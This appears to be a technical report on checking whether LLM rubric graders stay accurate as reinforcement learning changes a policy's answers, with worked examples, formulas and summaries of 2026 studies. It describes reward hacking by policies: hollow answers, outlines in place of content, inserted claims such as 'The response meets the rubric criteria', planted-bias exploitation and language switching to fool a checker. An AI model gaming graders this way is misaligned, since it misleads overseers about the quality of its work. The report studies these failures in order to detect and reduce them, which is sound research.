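# Re-validating rubric graders on outputs sampled from reinforcement learning checkpoints

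## How rubric scores become a training reward, and how graders are first validated

A rubric grader is a language model that scores another model's answers against a written list of requirements. Developers use such graders where no program can check an answer, as with medical advice or scientific explanation. The scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the model to write more answers like those that score higher. The model learns to produce whatever the grader rewards, including answers it rewards by mistake. Developers therefore compare the grader's verdicts with those of qualified people or a stronger model before training. Because training changes the model's answers, the grader may not be as accurate on the new ones. Re-validation repeats the comparison on answers sampled during training.

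### From verdicts to a number

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released a medical training set. One question in it asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man with metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, should get in the first four hours. He weighs 65 kg, his blood pH is 7.05 and his base deficit, a measure of that excess, is 40 mEq/L. A language model wrote the question's rubric of seven weighted criteria from a reference answer.

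Suppose the model in training restates the patient's weight and blood values, calculates the full deficit as 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, and advises giving about 150 mEq over four hours "for safety". The answer and verdicts are illustrative, but the rubric and weights below are real, with the wording shortened.

| Criterion | Weight | Grader | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies the formula: base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | 5 | met | met |
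| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | met | met |
| Explains that the first correction is only partial, to avoid the complications of overcorrecting | 4 | met | not met |
| Shows the calculation leading to 780 mEq before adjusting the dose | 3 | met | met |
| Reads the base deficit as a sign of severe acidosis | 2 | not met | not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | met | met |
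| Does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | −1 | met | met |

The last criterion describes a fault, so "met" means the answer has that fault. The grader and the expert disagree on the third criterion. The grader infers the missing explanation from the words "for safety" in the answer, but the expert requires the answer to state it.

In this report, the policy is the language model in training, and a checkpoint is a copy of it saved at a given training step. The grader is the model whose verdicts produce the reward. An expert is always a qualified person, and a reference grader is a stronger model, or a panel of them, that stands in for experts. The grader's score is a proxy reward because training raises the score, but the developers want the quality it is supposed to measure.

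To turn verdicts into a reward, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, add up the weights of the criteria that the grader marks as met and divide by the total of the positive weights:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, g_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $g_i$ is 1 if the grader marks it as met and 0 otherwise. The positive weights in the bicarbonate rubric sum to 22. The grader's verdicts give (5 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 3 − 1) / 22 = 19/22, or 0.86. The expert's verdicts would have given 15/22, or 0.68.

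Negative weights allow more than one convention. Under the formula above, an answer with many faults and few merits can score below zero. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead give credit for each fault the answer avoids and divide by the sum of all weights with their signs dropped, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i\, g_i + \sum_{w_i<0} |w_i|\,(1-g_i)}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

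The bicarbonate answer avoids no fault, so it gets 20/23, or 0.87. Gunjal and colleagues rephrase faults as virtues ("the response avoids misinformation") and replace the rubric's numbers with fixed weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. The same seven verdicts then yield 4.1/5.3, or 0.77, because omitting the risk now loses 17% of the available reward, up from 4 or 5%. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. That variant did best overall in their experiments, but it produces no verdicts on individual criteria for an expert to confirm or reject.

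The evidence on whether to keep negative criteria is mixed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) dropped them in *RubricHub* after comparing two policies on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics. The policy trained without negative criteria scored 66.2, and the one trained with them scored 63.2. They attribute the gap to the grader's low accuracy on negative criteria. In a similar comparison on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, Gunjal and colleagues found no difference, with a score of 37.2% either way.

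### From a number to a change in the model

All of these teams except Li and colleagues, who use a related algorithm, train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers (16 in Gunjal and colleagues' runs, 8 in Zhou and colleagues'), and the grader scores each one. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt, which is why GRPO runs often sample many answers per prompt.

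The harmful grading errors are therefore those that favour some answers in a group over others. Suppose the bicarbonate answer is in a group whose average reward is about 0.75. Training would reinforce the answer at the grader's score of 0.86, but would push the policy away from it at the expert's 0.68. One wrong verdict out of seven is enough to reverse the direction of learning. If the grader had wrongly passed the same criterion in every answer in the group, the mean would have risen by the same amount and the error would have cancelled out. An overall agreement figure does not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

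For any one prompt, the second score above is a straight-line function of the first, so after the subtraction and division both formulas produce the same advantages. The choice between them changes the average-reward curve that developers watch during a run, but not what the policy learns from a given set of verdicts. The fixed scale of Gunjal and colleagues is different because it changes the relative weights of the criteria.

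### Choosing a grader before training

A grader has to be fast. In Zhou and colleagues' medical runs, each training step covers 64 prompts with 8 answers each and an average of 11.5 criteria per rubric, which comes to 5,888 grader calls. Experts cannot work at that rate, and large models are slow and costly, so developers look for the smallest model that grades accurately enough. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five different graders, and that change alone produced a substantial spread in final scores.

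Developers usually validate graders on answers sampled from the base model, meaning the policy before reinforcement learning begins. Experts or a reference grader judge each answer on each criterion. The developers then run several candidate graders on the same answers and pick one that agrees well with those judgments at an acceptable price. Teams vary in whose answers they use and who judges them.

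Zhou and colleagues compared five candidate graders with expert human annotations on 940 criteria, then trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with each grader. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with a maximum of 1. F1 combines two kinds of error, passes the grader missed and passes it gave wrongly, into one score.

| Grader | Kappa with experts | F1 | Trained policy's score on HealthBench-500 |
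| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.58 | 0.81 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.90 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-32B (non-thinking) | 0.76 | 0.90 | 56.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.74 | 0.88 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 0.80 | 0.91 | 56.6 |

They chose Qwen3-32B because it best balanced agreement, training results and cost. Li and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this paper, report what looks like the same comparison, with 940 criteria and identical figures for the 7B and 30B graders. Li and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120B because the 235B model was several times slower.

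The graders in the second and fourth rows of the table both reach a kappa of 0.74 with experts, yet the policies trained on them finish 7.7 points apart on HealthBench-500, a 500-conversation sample of HealthBench. The chosen configuration had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points over three runs. The scores in the right-hand column come from GPT-4.1, not doctors. Even so, the gap suggests that agreement on a fixed set of answers does not fully capture how a grader behaves once a policy trains against it. The two graders may, for instance, make different kinds of mistakes at the same overall rate.

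Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, chose their grader without experts. They had GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 judge 40 base-policy answers to medical prompts, and used the majority view as the reference. Five candidate graders then made the same five types of judgment, including whether an answer meets a criterion and whether a statement is factually correct. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the highest average correlation, 0.714, followed by Qwen3.5-122B-A10B at 0.696. But on whether a criterion is met, the judgment that matters most for an ordinary rubric reward, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B scored higher, 0.735 against 0.719. With 40 answers, differences this small could easily change in another sample. The 0.714 also measures agreement with other models, and how often doctors would agree with this grader is unknown.

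Mahmoud and colleagues did both kinds of check on a larger scale, but used different answers for each. They compared candidate graders with the majority vote of a panel of three frontier models, using base-policy answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria in both fields, and GPT-4o-mini on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science. Separately, they compared the graders with medical and science experts on roughly 3,200 verdicts per field. GPT-OSS-120B again did better, with a macro-F1 (the average of F1 for passes and F1 for fails) of about 80 in both fields, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. However, the experts judged answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and never from the policy that was later trained with the graders.

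Other checks are smaller or narrower in scope. For *QUBRIC* (2026), human annotators labelled 100 rubric judgments, and the candidate graders agreed with them on 75 to 86%. With a sample of 100, an observed 86% is compatible with a true rate of about 78% to 91%. *Rubricon* (2026) compares model grading with expert grading on more than 3,400 pairs of answer and criterion from ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks. Its chosen grader, GPT-5 mini, also gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria across eight repeated runs. The 97.2% measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a grader can repeat an error every time.

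Agreement also depends on the grading prompt. In the *Rubricon* experiments, changing the prompt alone generally changed agreement with the experts. Prompt differences may help explain why Qwen3-30B-A3B did respectably in Zhou and colleagues' table but matched Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on only 61.9% of medical criteria. In the latter study, 37.1% of all its medical verdicts were passes the panel rejected. One team sent a single criterion per call, while the other sent the whole rubric at once. The studies may also have used different versions of the model, and they compared its verdicts with different references, experts in one study and models in the other. An agreement figure therefore applies to a specific grader, prompt and set of answers.

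### Repeating the check

Training changes the set of answers being graded. In Ryu and colleagues' medical experiment, a policy trained on the ordinary rubric reward wrote answers nearly four times as long as the base model's. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained on rubric scores for mathematics. In 48.1% of its answers to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the policy repeatedly rewrote and re-checked its own steps, often without coming to an end. None of the agreement figures above tracks a grader through changes like these.

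Does the agreement measured at step 0 still hold at step 200, or at step 600? To find out, developers have to repeat the comparison on on-policy answers, that is, answers from the policy as it stands at that step. The procedure in outline:

1. Before training, set aside prompts that the policy will not train on, and freeze their rubrics, the grader and the grading prompt. Write down how much loss of agreement would make the reward untrustworthy.
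2. Sample base-model answers to these prompts and have experts judge every criterion. Their agreement with the grader is the baseline.
3. At chosen checkpoints, sample new answers to the same prompts with the sampling settings used in training.
4. Give these answers to experts without revealing the checkpoint or the grader's verdicts. Mix in anchor responses, fixed answers that appear in every batch and reveal whether the experts' own standards have moved.
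5. Run the frozen grader on the same answers and compare its verdicts with the experts', criterion by criterion. Count wrong passes separately from wrong fails, and set both against the baseline.
6. Use the result to decide whether to continue, stop, return to an earlier checkpoint, or repair the grader and validate it again.

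## Why a grader that passed its first check can fail during training

A frozen grader gives an answer about the same score at step 600 as at step 0. If its agreement with experts falls while the experts' own standards don't change, the cause must be a change in the answers.

Training can lower agreement in two ways, through drift and through selection. In drift, the policy's answers become longer, more technical or differently laid out as it learns. The grader then has to judge text unlike anything in its first check, and may make more mistakes, scoring answers too high or too low. Selection occurs because training reinforces answers that outscore the rest of their group, whether they are good or just overrated. Over hundreds of steps, the kinds of answer that the grader overrates make up a growing share of the policy's output. This can happen even with kinds of answer that were in the first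 check, if there were too few of them to affect the result.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) write a grader's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Noise averages out over many answers. Bias favours the same features every time, so a policy can raise its score by producing more of them. Drift can change the size of both terms, and selection moves the policy towards answers with high bias.

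### A worked example with an unchanging grader

Suppose a policy writes ordinary answers, which make some right claims and some wrong ones, and hollow answers, which name a criterion's topic without making the claim it requires. All criteria have equal weight, so the reward equals the grader's pass rate. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Ordinary answers | Hollow answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria experts pass | 50% | 10% |
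| Criteria the grader passes | 50% | 70% |
| Agreement | 90% | 40% |
| False pass rate | 10% | 67% |
| False fail rate | 10% | 0% |

The false pass rate is the share of the criteria experts fail that the grader passes, and the false fail rate is the share of the criteria experts pass that the grader fails. Both can be calculated from the first three rows. On hollow answers, for instance, experts pass 10% of criteria and fail 90%. The grader passes the same 10% plus another 60% of all criteria, so its false pass rate is 60/90, or about 67%, and its false fail rate is 0%.

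If a share $h$ of the output is hollow, the reward is $0.5 + 0.2h$, the expert pass rate is $0.5 - 0.4h$, and agreement is $0.9 - 0.5h$.

| Hollow share of output | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Expert pass rate | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Agreement | 87.5% | 75% | 60% |
| False pass rate | 15% | 35% | 51% |
| False fail rate | 10% | 9% | 8% |

The reward rises steadily while quality, as judged by experts, falls by almost half. The grader scores each kind of answer the same way in every column, and only the proportion of each kind changes.

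The first check would have given little warning. In a sample of 940 criteria, the number Zhou and colleagues used, hollow answers would account for 47 verdicts if they made up 5% of the sample. About 28 of those verdicts would be wrong passes, out of roughly 118 errors in all. Agreement would be 87.5%, close to the 90% on ordinary answers alone.

The rise in hollow answers from 5% to 60% is an assumption, but the rewards imply that their share would increase. A hollow answer receives 0.20 more reward than an ordinary one on average, so it tends to have a positive advantage in any group that contains both. With 16 answers per prompt and a 5% hollow share, 56% of groups contain at least one hollow answer.

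### Why random errors of the same size do less harm

A different grader could also agree with experts on 87.5% of criteria at the start but make random errors, reversing 12.5% of the experts' verdicts whatever the answer. It would pass 50% of criteria on ordinary answers and 20% on hollow ones, so ordinary answers would score 0.30 higher and training would make hollow answers rarer. Training with the first grader has the opposite effect, even though both graders have the same initial agreement with experts.

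Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, give the general formula. When errors depend only on whether the criterion is truly met,

$$\text{grader's pass rate} = f + J \times \text{expert pass rate}, \qquad J = 1 - f - m,$$

where $f$ is the false pass rate and $m$ the false fail rate. Comparing answers within a group cancels $f$, so random errors shrink every real difference in quality by the factor $J$. Here $J$ is 0.75, which turns the experts' gap of 0.40 into 0.30. Even if the random grader got 40% of verdicts wrong, $J$ would be 0.2 and ordinary answers would still lead, by 0.08. The direction of learning reverses only when $J$ is negative.

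The biased grader has a positive $J$ on each kind of answer, 0.80 on ordinary ones and 0.33 on hollow ones. The formula still fails to predict the result of training, because the grader's error rates differ between the two kinds and the policy can change how often it writes each.

Experiments on tasks with known answers mostly support this. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But random error can still do harm. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30% of questions, where the formula predicts only slower learning. Another study held the amount of training fixed and found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

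Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic grading errors. They trained two small models on sums of several decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly, and then added errors to the checker. Moderate random error delayed learning but left the final result about the same. With a correct checker, accuracy reached 85.6%. It stalled at 64.3% when the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python".

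The policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly correct reasoning, while the one rewarded for "python" wrote code and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues found that two properties of a rewarded phrase largely determined the outcome: how often the policy already used it, and whether answers containing it tended to be right. Rewarding a common phrase led to collapse if the phrase tended to appear in wrong answers, and to a plateau if it tended to appear in right ones.

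The initial error rate poorly predicted how well training would turn out. In another test, the program accepted wrong answers within a margin on either side of the correct value, and training stalled once nearly every answer earned the reward. When the program accepted wrong answers on only one side, it made fewer errors at the start, but the policies ended up worse, apparently because the reward now pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

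These were arithmetic tasks with a single right-or-wrong reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted biases in a rubric reward by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer showed a chosen feature: particular words, a set format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with this reward on medical conversations and on instruction-following tasks. In six of the eight combinations of task and feature, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478.

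Exploitation began sooner in runs where the feature was already more closely associated with good answers. In the run where exploitation began at step 68, the feature was about equally common in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. In the run where it began at step 478, the odds of the feature appearing were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones. With only six runs, this pattern is only suggestive. Answers were also classed as good by a model's score without the bonus, not by an expert's judgment.

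### The errors graders make on rubric criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues studied grading errors that arose naturally during training. They trained policies on medical and science prompts with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they looked for criteria that the grader had newly begun to pass but all three models in their reference panel rejected. Four runs produced 53,447 such cases, which fall into three types of similar size. The examples below are illustrations based on the bicarbonate rubric.

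| Type of error | Share | Example of a wrong pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the patient's weight and blood values, and the answer uses only the weight |
| Treats implied content as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for an explanation of why the first correction is partial, and the answer says only "for safety" |
| Matches the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | The criterion asks for about 150 mEq over four hours, and the answer discusses early dosing without giving an amount |

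Nearly all the compound errors, 32.9% of the total, involve a criterion that requires two things and an answer that contains only one. The grading prompt included a clear instruction to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing, but the graders did not follow it in these cases.

The mix of error types barely changed over training and differed little between the two fields or between the graders. But wrong passes became more frequent under the weak grader, which produced about seven times as many as the strong one. In the worked example, too, the grader's weaknesses are fixed and the policy comes to trigger them more often. If the pattern holds elsewhere, the errors found in a first check can be used to predict the kinds of errors that will occur later, but not how many.

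However, models did all the sorting. GPT-5.4 read each criterion and the explanations from the grader and the panel, then wrote one sentence on why the grader was wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues grouped these sentences into types, and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano assigned each case to a type. GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, so its own verdicts had helped define the errors it explained. It was instructed not to mention the subject matter, which may have made medical and scientific errors look more alike than they are. Experts might sort the cases differently, or side with the grader on some of them. The count also leaves out criteria that the grader wrongly marked as failed.

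### Claims of correctness as a route to reward

A policy can also earn credit by asserting that its answer is good. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) reports this in a policy trained on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the grader. When asked to derive a formula from statistical physics, the policy described a derivation without giving one and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave it full marks. A policy that had been prepared differently wrote out explicit formulas for the same question and scored 0.648.

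Before reinforcement learning, the policy that made the claims learned to imitate complete answers by a larger model, which had seen the rubric and been told to maximise the score. The comparison policy wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's word-by-word probabilities on them. Both then trained against the same grader. After 600 steps, a search for tell-tale words and phrases flagged 75.2% of the first policy's answers and 1.7% of the comparison policy's.

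To measure how much credit the claims had earned, the researchers had the same grader rescore the flagged answers with a stricter prompt. They instructed it to award nothing for claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it passed. They then removed credit wherever the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer. Unflagged answers kept their original scores.

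| Policy | Flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First imitated complete answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| First matched word probabilities | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The stricter prompt accounts for almost all of the drop. It lowered the imitating policy's score to 0.422, and checking the quotations lowered it by only another 0.018. So the same model could withhold the credit when told what to look for, but it didn't under the original prompt, which asked only for yes-or-no verdicts.

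No expert graded these answers, so 0.404 doesn't measure their true quality. A stricter prompt could also fail criteria that an expert would pass. The comparison policy's stable score doesn't rule this out, since only 1.7% of its answers were regraded. Still, the score halved when the prompt changed, which shows that the original reward depended heavily on the grader's leniency.

Changing the larger model's instructions did not solve the problem. In a separate run, the model was told to write a complete answer, and its prompt no longer mentioned maximising the score. The policy that imitated those answers began writing outlines, with lines such as "Discuss the performance implications" instead of the discussion itself. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of its answers as outlines, and regrading cut the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362. These outlines are hollow answers in the sense of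 the worked example, and they appeared without anyone planting a bias.

Inflated scores can also remove the signal that training needs. At step 600 of the first run, all eight answers to a prompt received full rubric marks in 41.2% of groups. When every answer in a group has the same rubric score, that score can't favour an answer that contains a real derivation over one that only claims to.

### Graders facing newer answer-writing models

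Drift is easier to isolate outside reinforcement learning, where no policy is adapting to the grader. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model and had to pick the correct one. The questions had known answers, so checking the judges' choices didn't require experts or reference graders.

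On competition mathematics, all nine combinations of judge model and training method did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Some of that loss may come from harder questions. Each pair needs a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so the test drops questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, which probably leaves harder questions for stronger models.

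Retraining gives a cleaner comparison because both judges are scored on the same test. Judges trained on the newer models' answers beat those trained on older ones by 0.3 to 7.6 points. They lost at most 3.3 points on the older models' answers, and some improved. In some cases, unfamiliar questions caused larger losses than answers from unfamiliar models, up to 10.2 points.

These judges were specially trained on particular writers' answers and chose between pairs. Most rubric graders are general models prompted to judge one answer at a time, so the effect may not be the same size for them. Drift can also be much more severe. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without an answer key whose false pass rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing the answers got stronger, presumably because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. They also point out that almost all published error rates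 come from fixed sets of answers, so there is still little evidence on how well graders perform as the policy changes.

### When agreement need not fall

An overrated kind of answer spreads during training only if the grader overrates it by more than the real difference in quality. In the worked example, the grader overrates hollow answers by 60 points, and experts score them 40 points below ordinary answers. A grader that overrated them by only 35 points would give them 0.45, compared with 0.50 for ordinary answers. Training would then make hollow answers rarer, and agreement would rise from about 89% towards 90%.

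The policy also has to produce the overrated answers before training can reinforce them. In two of the eight settings that Wang, Hao and colleagues tested, the policy never exploited the planted bias. They suggest that phrases of blessing were too rare in instruction-following answers, and the rewarded format too rare in medical ones, though longer training might have changed this. The two policies in *OPD Before RL* had the same grader and questions, but only one came to rely on claims of correctness. A grader that works with one policy may therefore fail with another.

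If the grader's errors are mostly failing good answers, agreement may even improve during training. Egashira and colleagues trained two policies with a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. The checker's false fail rate began near 100% but dropped quickly, because one policy switched to Chinese and the other added repetitive text that confused the language detector. Both policies learned the arithmetic, but later than they would have with a correct checker.

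A sufficiently accurate grader can stay reliable throughout a run. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, Mahmoud and colleagues found no upward trend, in medicine or in science, in the share of newly passed criteria that their panel rejected. The grader still passed some criteria wrongly, though at a lower level, and the policy's answers still developed faults that no criterion covered.

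## Declines measured against stronger model graders

Expert time is expensive, so most teams that have followed a grader through training compared it with stronger models. Their results show whether the grader agrees less with those models as the policy changes. None of these teams had experts grade answers from the checkpoints, so the results don't show whether the grader also agrees less with experts.

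### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues started their four medical and science runs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two runs in each field differed only in the training grader, which was either the weak GPT-4o-mini or the strong GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, each policy answered the same 300 held-out prompts in its field. The training grader and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both graded the answers, using the same rubrics and grading prompt.

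Their main measure is the exploitation rate, the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}^{(t)}\, U_{i,k}^{(t)}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}^{(t)}}$$

Here $w_{i,k}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for prompt $i$. $N_{i,k}^{(t)}$ is 1 if the training grader passes the criterion at checkpoint $t$ after failing it at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. $U_{i,k}^{(t)}$ is 1 if all three panel models fail the criterion at checkpoint $t$. Suppose the grader newly passes three criteria of the bicarbonate rubric, with weights 5, 4 and 3, and all three panel models fail the one with weight 4. The rate for that answer is 4/12, or 33%.

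The formula counts only new credit because including old credit would obscure what the model is currently learning. If a grader has passed 1,000 criteria, 100 of them wrongly, and then passes 50 more, 30 of them wrongly, the error rate among all passes rises only from 10% to 12%, even though 60% of the new credit is undeserved.

With the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, then stayed at about those levels. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

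Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-grader medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points, much like the 7-billion-parameter policy. The panel scored the larger policies higher, but about the same share of their new credit was undeserved. Each configuration had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

A rising exploitation rate doesn't prove that the total number of wrong passes is growing. Policies probably learn the easier criteria first, and a criterion that stays passed counts as new only once. Later in training, fewer real improvements remain, so wrong passes can make up a larger share of the new credit even if their number stays constant. A criterion that flips between pass and fail also counts as new each time it passes again.

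Under the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply in both fields. The panel's reward, which credits a criterion only when all three models pass it, rose in medicine from 0.246 to about 0.379 by step 250 and was 0.360 at step 450. In science it rose from 0.302 to 0.357 by step 250 and was 0.353 at step 450. By the panel's standard, both policies ended better than the base model, but the training reward kept rising long after they had stopped improving.

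HealthBench is a second measure of the medical runs. Every 50 steps, the policies answered the same 1,000 HealthBench prompts, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers against the benchmark's physician-written rubrics. Scores are out of 100.

| Training step | Weak grader | Strong grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 400 | 28.0 | 31.3 |
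| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The weak-grader policy peaked at step 200 and then lost 1.5 points, or 19% of its gain (Mahmoud and colleagues report 25%, but the scores they list give 19%). The strong-grader policy peaked at 31.9 at step 350 and kept nearly all of that. A 1.5-point fall in a single run is modest. The gap of almost 4 points between the two policies at step 450 is better evidence that the choice of grader mattered, though the verdicts here came from GPT-4.1 rather than the physicians.

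### A reference score that rises and then falls

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a clearer decline with a similar design. They trained a medical policy and a science policy from Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, as the reference grader. Every 20 steps, both graders scored each policy's answers to prompts from outside the training set. The medical policy answered 1,000 prompts from the hardest part of HealthBench, and the science policy answered 368 from ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions.

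In medicine, the reference and proxy scores first rose together. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the reference score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Gao, Schulman and Hilton first measured this rise-then-fall curve in 2022, for learned reward models.

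The medical score fell only about 3 points from its peak, and part of that may be an artefact, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the true peak. The science score fell far too much for this to explain. By late in the science run, every answer reached the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

Yang and colleagues also compared the two graders criterion by criterion at step 600. The overcredited share is the percentage of all criteria that the training grader passes and the reference grader fails. The last row of the table is calculated from the other rows, assuming the reference grader's verdicts are correct.

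| At step 600 | Medicine, ordinary reward | Medicine, half of criteria dropped | Science, ordinary reward | Science, half of criteria dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training grader passes | 87.7% | 87.1% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Reference grader passes | 48.7% | 52.3% | 46.0% | 53.4% |
| Overcredited | 41.5% | 37.9% | 43.4% | 34.7% |
| Passed only by the reference grader | 2.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
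| False pass rate against the reference | 81% | 79% | 80% | 74% |

With the ordinary reward, the training grader and the reference grader disagreed on about 44% of criteria in each field, nearly always because the training grader gave credit that the reference grader did not. The training grader marked as failures only about one in five of the criteria that the reference grader marked as failures. The overcredited share was higher for smaller policies. In medicine, it averaged 40% over steps 400 to 600 for the 8-billion-parameter policy, 47% for the 4-billion-parameter policy and 58% for the 1.7-billion-parameter policy.

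The columns with half of the criteria dropped show the results of rubric dropout, the remedy the paper is named after. At each training step, it removes a random part of every rubric before calculating the reward. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well-organized", then raises the reward only on steps that keep that criterion.

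Dropping half of the criteria barely changed the peak reference score but slowed the decline. Over steps 400 to 600, the average reference score in medicine was 30.1% with dropout and 28.2% without it. In science, it was 57.4% with dropout and 50.4% without it. The science policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. Dropping near-duplicate criteria together added another 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the field and the size of the policy.

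In medicine, dropout hardly changed the false pass rate. The overcredited share fell mainly because the policy met more criteria, which left the grader fewer unmet criteria to pass by mistake. The larger medical policy's 2-point gain could also be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran one dropout setting twice, dropping half of the criteria for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy. The late reference scores were 23.1% and 26.2%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

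### Model verdicts on physician-written criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics three times, for 300 steps each, with Doubao-mini as the grader. It then tested the policies on about 8,000 physician-written HealthBench criteria that were not used in training. One example is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text. Two models judged whether the answers met the criteria. Doubao-lite is from the same family as the training grader, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro served as the reference.

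Before training, 27.5% of the criteria were passed by Doubao-lite but failed by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. After training, this overcredited share was 44.1%, 44.3% and 46.2% in the three runs. The test didn't include the training grader, Doubao-mini, so the result strictly applies only to Doubao-lite, a related model.

Doubao-lite was probably no easier to fool after training than before. The average score DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave on these criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. If that score roughly equals the share of criteria it passed, it failed about 46% of them before training and 74% afterwards. Doubao-lite passed about 60% of those failures both times (27.5 out of 46, and 45 out of 74), so on this estimate its false pass rate barely changed. It wrongly passed more criteria after training because the policy produced many more failures.

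The researchers retrained the policies and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to score their outputs on 300 prompts every 50 steps. Most of the decline came in the first 50 steps, when the average score fell from 55.8 to 35.9. By step 300 it had fallen to 23.8.

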